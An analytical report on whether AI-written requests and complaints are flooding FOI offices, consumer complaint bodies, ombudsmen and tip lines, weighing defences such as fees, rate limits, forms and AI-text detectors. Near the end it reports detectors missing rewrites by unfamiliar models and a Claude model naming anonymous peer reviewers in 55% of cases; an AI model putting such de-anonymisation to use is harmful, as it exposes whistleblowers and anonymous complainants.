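Requests to eSafety, the online safety regulator, rose by 2,288% in 2023–24, the most striking figure ministers cited. Attorney-General Michelle Rowland said that eSafety had received 600 requests from a single entity in three months. At two hours each (a guess), those would have occupied more than two full-time staff. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese cited the rise while warning that AI could let someone "disrupt an agency completely". But the requests came through an online tool that helped people ask for documents mentioning their own name or social media handle,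 according to Startup Daily. eSafety attributed many of them to an "end eSafety" campaign that aimed to divert its staff from other work. A web form was therefore enough to produce a deliberate flood of requests.

The best evidence of AI use is a statistic in the talking points. At one agency, almost 20% of the matters on hand about personal information and 50% of the others "included AI-generated content". The Attorney-General's Department didn't name the agency or explain how it had recognised AI text. The quoted wording could cover anything from a polished sentence to a whole request.

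Counting open requests also overstates the share of any type that takes longer to close. If AI-drafted requests made up a third of arrivals and stayed open twice as long as others, they would make up half of the open requests. Even an accurate estimate of the share of AI-drafted requests doesn't show how many of the people who sent them would have written in without AI.

Officials gave the inquiry a more modest and more believable account than ministers, who were warning about large numbers of automated requests. Celeste Moran, a senior official in the department, said that AI-assisted requests were often voluminous and hard to understand, and sometimes took several attempts to clarify. Services Australia's *Consultation submission Part 3 FOI Guidelines* also mentions requests written with ChatGPT. British authorities have described the same problem to the ICO, the UK regulator. This evidence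 points to more work per request.

Schmitz and colleagues include Australian FOI requests in their survey of floods and classify the case as a rise in number alone. But they relied on officials and other outside sources to link each surge to AI, so the entry doesn't independently support what the government said.

At a budget estimates hearing, the Greens senator David Shoebridge asked for one actual instance of a bot making requests, and Moran could offer only cases from abroad, Rintoul reported in *Attorney-General’s department unable to produce evidence to ‘AI bots’ claims behind FOI*. She said the bill was meant to "have one eye on the future". Shoebridge pointed out that a bot differs fundamentally from a person who drafts a request with AI, and officials at the hearing said they used AI tools themselves. The Senate also ordered the government to produce its evidence. According to the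 independent MP Scamps in *On the Freedom of Information Bill*, it received two US media reports and a list of talking points.

Bots may still have been sending requests. Agencies have no duty to record suspected AI use, and Australian law lets people apply without giving their name, so a well-designed bot could easily go unnoticed. But a government that wants to restrict a legal right on these grounds should be able to produce at least one case.

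The totals don't settle the matter either. Agencies received a record 43,456 requests in 2024–25, up 25% in a year. However, OAIC's *Annual Report Vol 2 2024 25*, from the federal information regulator, notes that the total also exceeded 40,000 in 2019–20. The new record was therefore less than 9% above the total for a year that ended well before ChatGPT appeared. The regulator said the drivers of the increase "should be examined".

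Strain has grown since then. Between July 2025 and March 2026, the OAIC received 46% more applications to review FOI decisions than a year earlier. Requests for extra time more than doubled, from 569 to 1,182. AI may have contributed to both increases, but so may poor administration. In May 2026 the national auditor judged the FOI work of the departments it examined only "partly effective", according to Sparke Helmore's *Australia's FOI system under review* (2026). The auditor looked at requests active in 2024, so some of the weaknesses it found predate the latest surge.

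### The American precedent

As an example from abroad, the department said that AI tools had generated thousands of requests at once in the United States. It said that requests had inundated election workers during the 2020 presidential election, and that Washington state had responded by letting agencies refuse requests they believed came from a bot.

The dates don't fit, because Washington's legislature added that power to the state's Public Records Act in 2017, three years before the election. The provision is also much narrower than Australia's bill. An agency may deny an automated request only if it is one of several from the same requester within 24 hours and answering them would seriously disrupt the agency's other work.

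The Brennan Center describes a flood of requests that people, rather than bots, sent to election offices before the 2022 midterms. National groups that promoted conspiracy theories about the 2020 result had mobilised them, and some asked for voting machine serial numbers or security protocols. The Brennan Center treats bots as a tool such campaigners might use in future. WIRED magazine was similarly cautious in the headline of one of the two articles behind the Australian talking points, warning that chatbots "could make it worse".

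US federal agencies publish annual counts of requests, response times and backlogs, but the counts have no category for AI. An office that receives a thousand similar requests in a week can document the burden without knowing whether the senders copied a template, used a chatbot or ran a script. To show automation, it needs other evidence, such as server logs or many requests submitted within seconds of each other.

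The Brennan Center recommends letting agencies disregard requests "shown to have been fraudulently transmitted by bots". Requiring evidence matters because the campaigners of 2022 were real people with a right to request records, and an official who disliked their politics would have had a motive to call them bots.

### Remedies that didn't match the problem

The government presented the fee as a deterrent to frivolous and automated requests. It hadn't set the amount, but most states and territories charge between A$30 and A$57.65, and critics expected about A$50. People asking for their own information would have paid nothing. Many of the eSafety requests sought documents about the requester, so the fee would probably not have applied to much of the flood that ministers used to justify the bill.

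The A$50 fee wouldn't have raised much money. About 11,300 of the requests in 2024–25 weren't for personal information. Charging for each of them would have brought in A$565,000, well under 1% of what the system cost the year before. Any real saving had to come from deterring people from making requests. The OAIC expected fewer requests, but the fee would have applied to freelance journalists as well as frivolous requesters. A reporter who sent a hundred requests in a year would have owed A$5,000. The Australian Lawyers Alliance pointed out that hostile foreign governments, another threat cited by ministers, would hardly notice the charge.

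The bill would also have required every requester to give their full name. This would have ruled out M. Public, but a program can fill in a name as easily as the student did on the FCC docket. To stop that, agencies would have needed to check identities, which would have put whistleblowers and people without the right documents at some disadvantage. The department's own reason for the rule was that some anonymous requesters threatened staff and couldn't be declared vexatious because nobody could prove that the requests came from one person.

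The 40-hour cap would have limited the work created by sprawling requests, whether people or machines wrote them, but it would also have let agencies refuse some valuable ones. Emily Mitchell, an investigative researcher, told the inquiry that several of her projects would have exceeded the cap, including one on hundreds of incidents in immigration detention. Agencies could still have chosen to answer such requests, but the cap would have given an agency with something to hide easy grounds to refuse.

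The power to refuse an individual vexatious request was better suited to the eSafety campaign. The Centre for Public Integrity, which opposed much of the bill, supported this power because requesters could ask the Information Commissioner to review a refusal.

Other parts of the bill were unrelated to the number of requests. It would have exempted documents for which submission to Cabinet was a "substantial" purpose, whereas the existing law required it to be the "dominant" one. It would also have added reasons for withholding officials' advice. The law firm Mallesons noted in *Hey Chat GPT* (2025) that the bill did not address the use of AI to make requests.

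Several of these ideas were older than chatbots, so AI can't have been the original reason for them. A government review recommended a 40-hour cap in 2013, and another called for more protection for frank advice in 2015. The government may sincerely have believed that bots were a threat, and it had other arguments about cost and staff safety. But the bot claim gave old proposals new urgency, and it encouraged the public to see a package that included more Cabinet secrecy as a defence against machines. That is a good reason to judge each restriction separately, by which kind of submission it would stop.

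The Nightly's *Labor’s blame of ‘AI bots, foreign actors, criminal gangs’ for FOI attack* reports that Shoebridge suggested a narrower remedy, putting a CAPTCHA on departments' online forms. The regulator already recommends in its guidelines that agencies consider this. It also notes there that the law doesn't require anyone to use a form, so a bot could send an email instead. Parliament could have prevented this by letting agencies redirect bulk email requests to the form, with an alternative for people who can't use it.

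The Senate committee, chaired by a Labor senator, accepted the department's evidence and recommended passing the bill. The House of Representatives passed it on 6 November 2025, after the government softened the rule on naming people when someone else makes a request for them. The Senate never passed the bill and removed it from its agenda on 5 March 2026, according to the bill's official history (Parliament of Australia, *Freedom of Information Amendment Bill 2025*, 2025).

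### Requests and appeals in Britain

Information requests can rise sharply for reasons unrelated to AI. The National Archives received 321% more requests in 2025 than in 2022, and the UK government's *Freedom of Information statistics January to March 2026 bulletin* (2026) explains that the increase was caused by the transfer of about 8.5 million military service records from the Ministry of Defence. Chatbots spread over almost exactly the same period, and TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* reports that many British public servants blame them for a surge in complaints.

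British authorities can't reject a request just because AI wrote it, so they rely on their existing powers. Of these, asking for clarification suits AI-written requests best, because they often contain a simple question. But it takes staff time, and the requester may use the same chatbot to write the reply.

The clearest recent surge is in appeals to the Scottish Information Commissioner by requesters unhappy with an authority's answer. Appeals rose by 83% in 2025–26, from 593 to 1,084, while requests rose by 13% to 111,241, according to the Commissioner's *Open Update* (2026). If requesters had appealed at the previous year's rate, there would have been about 670 appeals. The other 414 or so came from requesters appealing more often.

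Hamilton attributed part of the increase to AI-supported appeals. This is plausible because appeals often involve arguing about legal exemptions, and a chatbot helps more with that than with asking what a council spent on roads. But nobody has published a count of appeals involving AI, and authorities may also have given people more reason to appeal.

Hamilton found wholly or partly for the requester in 77% of decisions, so most of the appeals that reached a decision were not frivolous. A fee high enough to halve the number of appeals would have discouraged many people with good cases. His office closed 14% more cases than the year before, but the number of new appeals rose much more. He asked for a modest increase in funding.

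## Consumer complaint bodies and tip lines

Most requesters who got a decision from the Scottish Information Commissioner were at least partly right. Bodies that handle complaints about lenders and landlords have grown even faster, and many of the complaints they receive also seem valid.

*Агенти штучного інтелекту завалюють державні служби своїми запитами* (Sizov, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch article, gives two main examples of surging demand: complaints to the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rose fivefold after 2022, and complaints to England's Housing Ombudsman rose from 2,600 to just over 7,000. Both bodies are certainly much busier, but neither rise alone is good evidence about AI, and the housing figure probably counts the wrong thing.

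### Credit reports and the CFPB

The CFPB takes complaints about banks, lenders, debt collectors and credit bureaus. It forwards most complaints to the company concerned, which has 15 days to answer, or 60 if it needs longer. The totals below come from the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), which gives no figure for 2022.

| Year | Complaints | Average yearly growth since the row above |
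|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 352,400 | |
| 2021 | 994,000 | 68% |
| 2023 | 1,657,600 | 29% |
| 2024 | 3,187,900 | 92% |
| 2025 | 6,635,400 | 108% |

A fivefold rise would mean about 1.3 million complaints in 2022, which fits the years on either side. But complaints had nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and growth slowed over the next two years. The sharpest acceleration is recent. CFPB (2025), a report on credit bureaus, counts just over 5.6 million complaints from January 2024 to June 2025, so roughly 2.4 million arrived in the first half of 2025 and 4.2 million in the second.

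Credit reporting accounts for about 90% of the growth since 2019, with complaints rising from around 155,000 to 5.8 million. The number of people complaining must have risen by less, because one person can name up to four companies in a session and each counts as a separate complaint. About 5.1 million complaints in 2025 concerned the three big bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion. If everyone had named all three, those complaints would have taken only 1.7 million sessions. The CFPB also says that people now file more complaints per session and come back more often.

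Credit-repair firms charge customers for getting damaging entries removed from their credit reports. A true record of a missed payment hurts a borrower as much as a false one, so these firms have a reason to dispute both. In a June 2026 statement, the CFPB blamed part of the increase on these firms, social media influencers who tell followers to complain, new businesses that dispute accurate information, and AI tools that act for individuals. It didn't estimate how much each contributed. The credit bureaus blame credit-repair firms and AI bots, according to National Mortgage News' *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*.

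*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) examined 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 to estimate how much of the text came from chatbots. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports AI-assisted shares by state for the first eight months of 2024, including 17.4% in California and 16.6% in New York. If 17% of all complaints in 2024 involved AI, that would be about 540,000, or roughly a third of the increase over 2023. So even if none of those people would have complained without a chatbot, chatbots would not explain most of that year's growth. The same may not hold for 2025, when complaints doubled again and chatbots had improved.

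Rates of AI use ranged from 2.6% in West Virginia to 29.2% in Arkansas, a surprisingly wide gap for two states with similar levels of income and education. A few prolific credit-repair firms might explain some of the gap, but this is a guess. Within big cities, AI use was somewhat higher in areas where fewer people had degrees (21.4% against 17.8% by the third quarter of 2024). We'd expect this if chatbots help people who find formal letters difficult, though the figures are for neighbourhoods, not individual writers.

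### How many of the complaints are bogus?

The CFPB's annual report says AI lets "bad actors" flood the system with duplicate and spurious complaints. Its best figures come from the companies, which in 2025 returned about 469,800 complaints for suspected fraud and 63,200 because an unauthorised third party was involved. Together these were 9% of the complaints the CFPB forwarded. Companies also returned 302,200 as duplicates, which the CFPB leaves out of its totals.

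These figures rely on the judgment of the companies named in the complaints. One credit bureau made more than 90% of the fraud returns, and all other companies together made fewer than 47,000. It seems more likely that this bureau suspects fraud more readily than that fraudsters prefer it, because someone trying to clean up a credit record would normally want to change it at all three bureaus. The CFPB also found that companies used the response categories differently.

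The three big credit bureaus closed 1.3 million complaints with non-monetary relief, such as a correction, in 2024 and 2.1 million in 2025. Relief doesn't prove that a complaint was right, because a bureau may delete an entry it can't verify in time, and companies defined relief in different ways. Still, the number of complaints closed with relief rose by about 60% in a year, which we wouldn't expect if nearly all the growth in complaints were junk. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, says the totals reflect real mistakes in people's credit reports, according to PYMNTS's *CFPB Revises Complaint Portal After Credit Reporting Surge*.

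The CFPB's web form sorts complaints by product and company, so its staff didn't have to read all 6.6 million letters. Of the complaints it forwarded, the agency sent 97% within a day, and companies answered more than 99% on time. The big credit bureaus therefore did most of the work, each receiving an average of about 4,700 complaints per day. The flood hurt the CFPB partly because the agency uses complaints to spot trouble in financial markets, and a surge in form letters from credit-repair clients can look like a surge in errors.

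In June 2026 the CFPB announced that it would count complaints needing manual review as backlog only once they had waited more than 30 days. Separating new complaints from older ones is reasonable, but the change makes any later fall in the backlog hard to interpret.

### New checks at the CFPB

Since February 2026, people have had to click through warnings that they must dispute an error with the credit bureau before complaining to the CFPB. Cooley's *CFPB Adds Disclosures to Consumer Complaint Portal* notes that a trade group had suggested a similar notice. The agency has since started verifying an email address and mobile number for each new account, and plans to check postal addresses. It has also considered limiting complaints from a single phone number or internet address, according to National Mortgage News' *Experts weigh whether CFPB database tweaks help or hurt*.

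The warning may not stop many complaints. In 88% of the credit reporting complaints that companies answered in 2025, people said they had already tried to resolve the problem with the company, though the CFPB notes that companies report a different rate. If those people were telling the truth, the rule would affect at most about 12% of complaints, or some 700,000 a year. The warning could also deter people it wasn't meant for. In *New Actions Targeted at Discouraging People from Challenging the Big Three*, the National Consumer Law Center objects that the warnings appear even to people complaining about mortgages or debt collectors, and says the CFPB gave no evidence of widespread abuse.

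Verifying phone numbers should make it harder to complain in a stranger's name, which would help with the third-party complaints. It does little to stop a credit-repair firm whose client willingly shares the verification code. People with a real error to report but no mobile phone now face an obstacle that the firm does not.

### Mould, new laws and the Housing Ombudsman

The Housing Ombudsman settles disputes between landlords and tenants in England, mostly in social housing. According to its *Annual Complaints Review 2024-25*, it made 7,082 decisions that year, which is probably where the figure of "just over 7,000" complaints comes from. A count of decisions mainly measures how fast the office works. The count could have risen because the office hired more people, even if it received no extra complaints.

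The number of cases accepted for investigation is a better measure of demand, and it rose more, from 2,253 in 2020–21 to more than 13,000 in 2025–26 (Housing Ombudsman, 2026). Staff would have had to make 84% more decisions than in 2024–25 to keep up with 13,000 cases.

Much of the growth came too early for chatbots to have caused it. Local Government Lawyer reports that more than 5,000 complaints reached formal investigation in what was evidently 2022–23, a year that ended four months after ChatGPT's release. If that is the same measure, annual growth in cases was about 49% before chatbots became common and 38% afterwards. The ombudsman attributed the earlier spike to poor housing conditions, changes in the law, media attention and the inquest into the death of Awaab Ishak, a two-year-old who had lived in a mouldy flat in Rochdale. That inquest ended in November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's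 release, so marking the month on a chart can't separate their effects.

The ombudsman's 2026 announcement doesn't mention AI. In an earlier review, quoted by Local Government Lawyer, he said he expected both residents and landlords to use it more in complaints. AI could well have helped some tenants complete their landlord's complaints procedure and reach him. But he upheld 71% of complaints in 2024–25, which suggests that the main problem was the housing.

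Other complaint bodies have also become busier. The Property Ombudsman, which handles complaints about letting agents, reported "unprecedented demand" and said the Renters' Rights Act was changing how people thought about challenging bad practice (Letting Agent Today, *Renters Rights Act triggers huge rise in complaints about letting agents*, 2026). Complaints to the Local Government Ombudsman passed 20,000 for the first time in 2024–25 (News from the Ombudsman, *Annual review of complaints launched*, 2025). Neither body gives a count of AI-written complaints.

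While the CFPB has made complaining harder, the Housing Ombudsman is expanding. It plans to hire almost 80 more caseworkers and settle simpler cases earlier. Landlords, who can prevent complaints, will pay for this through an annual fee that has risen from £8.03 to £9.64 per home, while tenants still pay nothing. The office is also considering charges that reward good complaint handling. But the process is slow, and tenants may have to live with disrepair while they wait. The ombudsman expects cases to rise by another 60% in 2026–27, and its target is to resolve 80% within 12 months.

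### Longer letters to councils, schools and MPs

Councils tend to complain about the length of submissions as much as their number. Thomas (2026) reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that Newport City Council in Wales describes a "wave" of AI-assisted comments and complaints that is "only growing". The council fears that it will obscure important issues and add to staff workloads. TechRadar adds that staff elsewhere face the extra work without extra money.

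*Addressing the challenge of AI-generated complaints*, by the law firm CMS, describes the same long, unclear letters and invented legal references that trouble FOI offices and courts. It adds that the letters' tone can do harm. A parent annoyed about a school trip may send the head teacher a string of legal threats, and the school then responds defensively when a phone call might have settled the matter.

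MPs' caseworkers take up many of the same grievances, and TechRadar lists them among those struggling. Nobody seems to have published a count of AI-written letters to MPs or of the hours spent handling them. A constituent can easily have a chatbot adapt one complaint about a leak for the council, the ombudsman and the MP, so three offices may be working on the same problem, each recording it as a separate piece of correspondence.

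CMS suggests that organisations consider word limits and structured forms, but doesn't report that any have adopted them. It also notes that organisations often don't have to answer every point in a long letter. Leaving some points unanswered may be the easiest way to save staff time, because the complainant loses nothing as long as staff identify the real grievance. A form could help by asking what happened, when, and what the person wants done. The CFPB's form shows that this can work at enormous scale, though its complaints fall into more predictable categories than a council's do. Someone whose housing problem also involves a disability and a benefit claim might need a phone call instead.

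The charity Parentkind and the Department for Education have published guidance asking parents to keep school complaints clear and relevant and to use AI "with caution". CMS is wary of using AI to write the replies because staff could disclose confidential information or send out more errors, and an impersonal reply may make the dispute worse.

### Protest floods in Texas and Utah

Some people submit complaints to make the complaint system fail. In September 2021 a Texas law began letting private citizens sue anyone who helped a woman get an abortion after about six weeks of pregnancy. The campaign group Texas Right to Life ran a website for anonymous tips. Opponents on TikTok encouraged each other to fill it with junk, including memes and accusations against the state's governor, and one activist wrote a script that automatically submitted invented reports.

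The script needed no language model because it only had to fill in a form with made-up details. Texas Right to Life appears never to have published how many bogus tips it received or how it sorted them. The site went offline because its host, GoDaddy, dropped it for breaking rules on collecting information about people without their consent, not because of the bogus tips.

In May 2024 Utah's state auditor, John Dougall, opened an online form that a new law required him to provide. It let people report public bodies, such as schools, that weren't enforcing restrictions on which bathrooms transgender people could use. More than 10,000 reports arrived in about a week, and Dougall said that none seemed legitimate. His staff could dismiss some at a glance, but others looked credible, and it took much longer to find that the names or places were fake. There is no sign that AI played an important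 part. Activists had shared the link, and thousands of people were willing to write a few lines.

AI would matter mainly by making more of the reports look credible. Suppose one in five of the 10,000 reports looked plausible and took ten minutes to check, while the rest took ten seconds (both times are guesses). Staff would need about 355 hours, nearly all of them for the plausible reports. If a chatbot made all 10,000 plausible, staff would need about 1,667 hours.

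The protesters in both states wanted to shield people from the laws, so for them it was a success when a true report got lost among the fake ones. This limits how much a filter can help the agency, since discarding too many reports gives the protesters what they wanted.

### The CyberTipline and urgent reports

The CyberTipline is the US clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), a non-profit, runs it and passes reports to the police. Most reports come from technology companies, which must report such material when they find it. The law largely lets them decide how much detail to include.

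NCMEC counted 4,700 reports connected with generative AI in 2023, 67,000 in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. The vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had scanned data collected for training AI models and matched files against known abuse images. Such a match generally points to an existing image that somebody had posted online. It doesn't show whether anyone used AI to make a new one, so the 2025 increase is not good evidence of a surge in machine-made abuse images. Amazon also said it had set its scans to over-report, which produces many false positives.

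NCMEC said it couldn't act on the Amazon reports because they didn't show where the material had come from. Without a web address, an account or an upload time, the police can't trace a suspect. If each report took two minutes to open, which is a guess, one person would need about 17 working years to open a million. Reports from a single company are easy to set aside together, but incomplete reports scattered among the others are worse, because an investigator has to open each one and try to trace the missing details before learning that it can't be acted on. Realistic AI-made images may also lead investigators to spend time searching for a child who doesn't exist.

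Software companies face a milder version of this problem with bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws. Sizov describes inboxes full of poor reports written by LLMs. Few reveal a serious flaw, but the companies have to check them promptly because any one might.

On a hotline, delay can do more damage than the extra work. Suppose staff can read 500 reports a day and normally receive 400, four of them urgent. If 600 bogus reports also arrive each day and staff read everything in order, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After a week, a new report of a child in immediate danger would go unread for another week. If staff instead read a random half of each day's reports, they answer on time but miss, on average, two of the four urgent ones.

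Someone whose credit complaint is lost can send it again, but a frightened child may not make a second report, and a neighbour may assume that the police are already dealing with the problem. A hotline therefore has to tolerate many more false alarms than a complaint office does, and can't safely use a filter that discards suspicious reports unread. It could put them in a second queue, as Clarkesworld does with stories, but someone would have to check that queue within hours. Letting people mark a report as urgent helps honest callers, but anyone trying to flood the line can also mark their reports as urgent.

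## What the cases have in common, and which defences worked

The table compares the eight cases. The AI column records how strong the evidence is that senders used AI, not whether AI caused the rise in submissions, which is harder to show.

| Case | What rose | Evidence of AI use | Can the institution refuse submissions? | Main response | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC docket, 2017 | Number, fakery | None; senders used templates and a name generator | No, but it may disregard volume | State investigation and settlements | Six firms paid about $5 million, up to six years later |
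| Test comments and letters, 2019–20 | Fakery, on a small scale | Certain; the researchers generated the text | CMS had to consider comments; legislators needn't reply | CMS removed the comments once Weiss confessed | Site published all 1,001; legislators replied to AI letters almost as often |
| California air rules, 2025 | Number, some fakery | Unproven; CiviClick denies it | Hardly, but the board decides what weight to give comments | Enquiries to 172 senders; a new state law | Five replies; true extent of fakery unknown |
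| Clarkesworld | Number | Strong, but based on the editor's judgment | Yes, without giving reasons | Brief closure, then a separate queue for suspicious stories | Open since March 2023, at a cost in the editor's time |
| Courts | Number, paperwork per case, invented citations | Strong for the text, disputed as a cause | No | Fines, disclosure rules | Federal filings still rising in 2025 |
| Peer review and arXiv | Number, invented references | Strong for the text, partial as a cause | Yes | Author cap, rejections, bans | Record month at arXiv after the cap began |
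| Freedom of information | Number, length | Officials' impressions; no confirmed bot in Australia | Only on legal grounds | Australian bill with a fee and a 40-hour cap | Bill failed |
| Complaint bodies | Number, length, some fakery | Measured in a minority of CFPB complaints | Within limits | Warnings and phone checks at the CFPB; more staff at the Housing Ombudsman | Too early to tell |

Clarkesworld is the only case where a response clearly kept the system working, and the evidence for that comes mostly from Neil Clarke himself. Few officials are as free as he is to reject submissions without giving a reason or to rewrite the intake software within weeks.

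People who proved fakery usually did so by checking specific evidence rather than judging the prose. BuzzFeed News compared upload records with a known data breach. The San Francisco Chronicle asked people whether they had sent the emails in their names. GPTZero's staff looked up references, and ICML's organisers searched reviews for phrases they had planted. An institution that keeps good records of who submitted what, and follows up on a sample, may therefore learn more about fakery than one that buys a detector.

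### What each defence can stop

| Defence | More submissions | Longer submissions | Fakery | Who may lose out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee | Helps if each submission is worth little to its sender | No | Makes bulk fakes dearer | People short of money |
| Identity check | Only with a rate limit | No | Stops some false names, but no invented facts | People without documents or a phone; whistleblowers |
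| Rate limit | Helps if a few people send most of them | No | No | Honest people with a lot to submit |
| Structured form | No, and may attract more | Yes | Can expose missing or invalid details | People whose problem doesn't fit the form |
| AI-text detector | Only where rules restrict AI text | No | Misses fakes that people wrote | Honest writers it flags; people who need help with writing |
| AI triage | Yes | Yes | Some | People whose submissions the software misjudges |
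| More staff | Yes | Yes | Yes, if they have time to check | Nobody, though someone has to pay |

A fee deters people only if it is more than they expect to gain from submitting. A $3 fee would have wiped out the average expected gain from submitting a story to Clarkesworld. The federal courts' $405 fee did not prevent a surge in self-represented filings, presumably because a lawsuit can be worth thousands of dollars.

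Charging by length discourages long submissions, but applicants adapt. The European Patent Office charges extra for each claim beyond the fifteenth and each page beyond the thirty-fifth. According to research cited by Naito, applicants responded to higher claim fees by filing fewer claims that together gave the same protection. Where there were fees for claims but effectively none for pages, descriptions grew longer for two decades. A chatbot makes this kind of adjustment easy because it can condense forty pages into fifteen, leaving the examiner with denser text.

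A rate limit has to be combined with an identity check, because people can otherwise get around the limit by opening more accounts, and a check alone lets one verified person send a thousand letters. Even together, they don't restrict how long a submission can be. Naito simulated the effect of limiting the number of submissions, using assumed growth rates. If submissions didn't grow longer or more complex, the limit kept the load within capacity for all 30 years of the simulation. The assumptions guarantee this result, because offices start with a load of no more than half their capacity and the limit lets submissions no more than double. If submissions did grow longer or more complex, the limit alone did worse than ordinary staff growth in 55% of runs and better in 16%, partly because Naito assumed that running it would take resources from hiring.

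Structured forms shift some of the work back to the sender. Ma proposes that scientists submit a "blueprint" with each paper, a diagram linking every claim to its evidence and assumptions. The author draws it once so that each reviewer doesn't have to reconstruct the argument, which could make an honest paper much quicker to check. But someone who fabricates an experiment can have a chatbot draw the diagram too, and Ma acknowledges that drawing a good one takes expert judgment.

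AI triage has the widest reach of the defences in the table, and its risks depend on what happens after the software sorts the submissions. Clarkesworld's software only assigns each submission to a queue, which protects writers from its mistakes but saves Clarke no time. Letting software reject submissions would save time, but Ma cites tests in which AI tools found far too few of the serious errors in scientific manuscripts to serve as a filter. Many countries also restrict automated decisions by government.

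Hiring more staff doesn't exclude any submitters. Doubling the staff postpones overload by the same amount of time as a fee that halves submissions, because both double the ratio of capacity to load. Neither will prevent overload if the load keeps growing. If it grows by 30% a year, even a measure that permanently removed 95% of the load would postpone overload by only 11.4 years.

### How much to trust a detector's flag

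The value of a flag depends on how much of the pile is AI-written. If that share is $\pi$, and a detector catches a share $t$ of AI texts and wrongly flags a share $f$ of human ones, the proportion of its flags that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}.$$

A detector's flags are more likely to be correct when more of the submissions are AI-written. Suppose a detector catches 90% of AI text and wrongly flags 2% of human text. If 20 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, it flags 18 of them and about 20 human ones, so more than half of its flags are wrong. If 180 are AI-written, it flags 162 of them and about 16 human ones, so 91% of its flags are right. In February 2023 Clarke reported that 38% of that month's submissions had led to bans. If that share were AI-written, the same detector would flag 342 AI submissions and about 12 human ones. Each honest writer would still have a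 2% chance of being wrongly flagged in all three cases.

The best current detectors wrongly flag far fewer people than this. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models and commercial detectors on 36,427 documents. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Pangram's version 4.1 each caught about 97% of the texts that AI had written from its own ideas. Of 9,687 English texts by people, Gemini flagged one and Pangram none. If AI wrote 20 of every 1,000 submissions, an office with Gemini's results would correctly flag about 19 of those 20, and would wrongly flag about one person's text in every 10,000 submissions.

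Those results may not hold everywhere, because the false positive test left out all writing in other languages. One author also works at Pangram. Gemini flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram classified as human, though some of those flags may have been right.

The study also found that the newest models, given a careful prompt, are about as reliable as specialised detectors. That makes Granta's publisher, whom people mocked for asking Claude about a disputed story, look more reasonable. But the prize organisers cleared the author of misconduct, and the story won.

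Price is less of an obstacle than it was in 2023, when Clarke complained about it to Kotaku. At Pangram's standard price of five cents per 100 words, a 4,000-word story costs $2 to check, or nearly $30,000 a year for Clarkesworld's 14,805 submissions. For documents averaging about 750 words, Desai and colleagues paid $27 per 1,000 documents to use OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 for Pangram.

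Detectors are weaker on the kind of text that most of these offices receive, where a person supplies the facts and the grievance and a chatbot only writes them up. For example, a tenant might tell a chatbot about the mould in the bathroom and ask for a letter. The leading models detected AI prose in roughly 80% of such texts.

Nakajima and Mizuno (2026), in *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, found much larger gaps. They had 23 models reduce abstracts published before ChatGPT to key points, then rewrite the abstracts from those points. Pangram's then-current version wrongly flagged one of 5,000 original abstracts, but it missed 6.5% of the rewrites by GPT-5 and 79.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, a model from Meta. If 180 of 1,000 submissions were like the Muse-Glimmer rewrites, the detector would flag about 36, and the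 office would conclude that AI use was rare. Pangram has since replaced that version, but the new one could also miss text from the next unfamiliar model. A year-to-year change in the measured share of AI text may therefore partly reflect people switching chatbots.

Running more detectors doesn't solve this without wrongly flagging more human abstracts. Nakajima and Mizuno trained one detector for each of the 23 models and set each to flag 1% of human abstracts. If the detectors' mistakes had been independent, $1 - 0.99^{23}$, or about 21%, of the human abstracts would have been flagged by at least one detector. Because their mistakes overlapped, the actual figure was 11.9%, or about one in eight. A single detector trained on all 23 models wrongly flagged under 1% but missed a third of the Muse-Glimmer rewrites.

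A detector's error rate also depends on its settings. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) ran the detector GPTZero on essays from before ChatGPT and found very few false positives. The rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. Detectors can also disagree with each other. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025), GPTZero classified 108 of 500 articles as human-written that Pangram had labelled as AI-generated.

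The 2026 position-paper track at NeurIPS used such scores to enforce its rules, which allowed AI only for copy-editing and similar small changes. Pangram's score is the percentage of text windows it flags. At the default window of 250 to 350 words, 42.7% of papers scored 90% or more, compared with 12.7% at about 100 words. The organisers chose the smaller windows to avoid overstating AI use, although three of ten test papers written entirely by ChatGPT then scored below 90%. They rejected 178 submissions outright. For another 123, they asked the authors to prove, from saved drafts, that the substance was theirs. Authors who had followed the rules but kept no drafts would have struggled to do so.

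### Authorship and merit

NeurIPS had reason to care who wrote the text because its rules restricted AI writing. Most public bodies need to know the facts behind a complaint or request, such as whether a landlord ignored a leak or whether an agency holds a record.

Cohen-Sasson found that federal judges dismissed complaints flagged as AI-drafted only somewhat more often than other complaints. A court that threw out every flagged complaint would have rejected the 39% that did not end in dismissal, and would still have had to handle all the weak complaints that people wrote themselves. On the FCC docket, a perfect detector of AI-written text would have passed all 18 million fake comments, since none of the known methods used a language model.

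Authorship tools also create a new risk for people who submit anonymously. Desai and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from 2020 that had never been public, and it correctly named the reviewer in 55% of cases. It relied on prior exposure to the reviewer's other writing. Another Claude model named the author of under 2% of texts by people it reported not recognising, so most complainants face little risk, though a whistleblower who also writes a popular blog might be identified.

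### Which services are most exposed

Schmitz and colleagues list 13 factors that may predict how likely a flood is and how much damage it would do. Five concern likelihood: what AI agents can do, who has access to them, how easily they can use the service, how much effort a submission used to take, and what people stand to gain. The other eight concern damage, and include the service's ability to absorb a surge, any legal duty to process everything, and whether its budget is based on many eligible people not applying.

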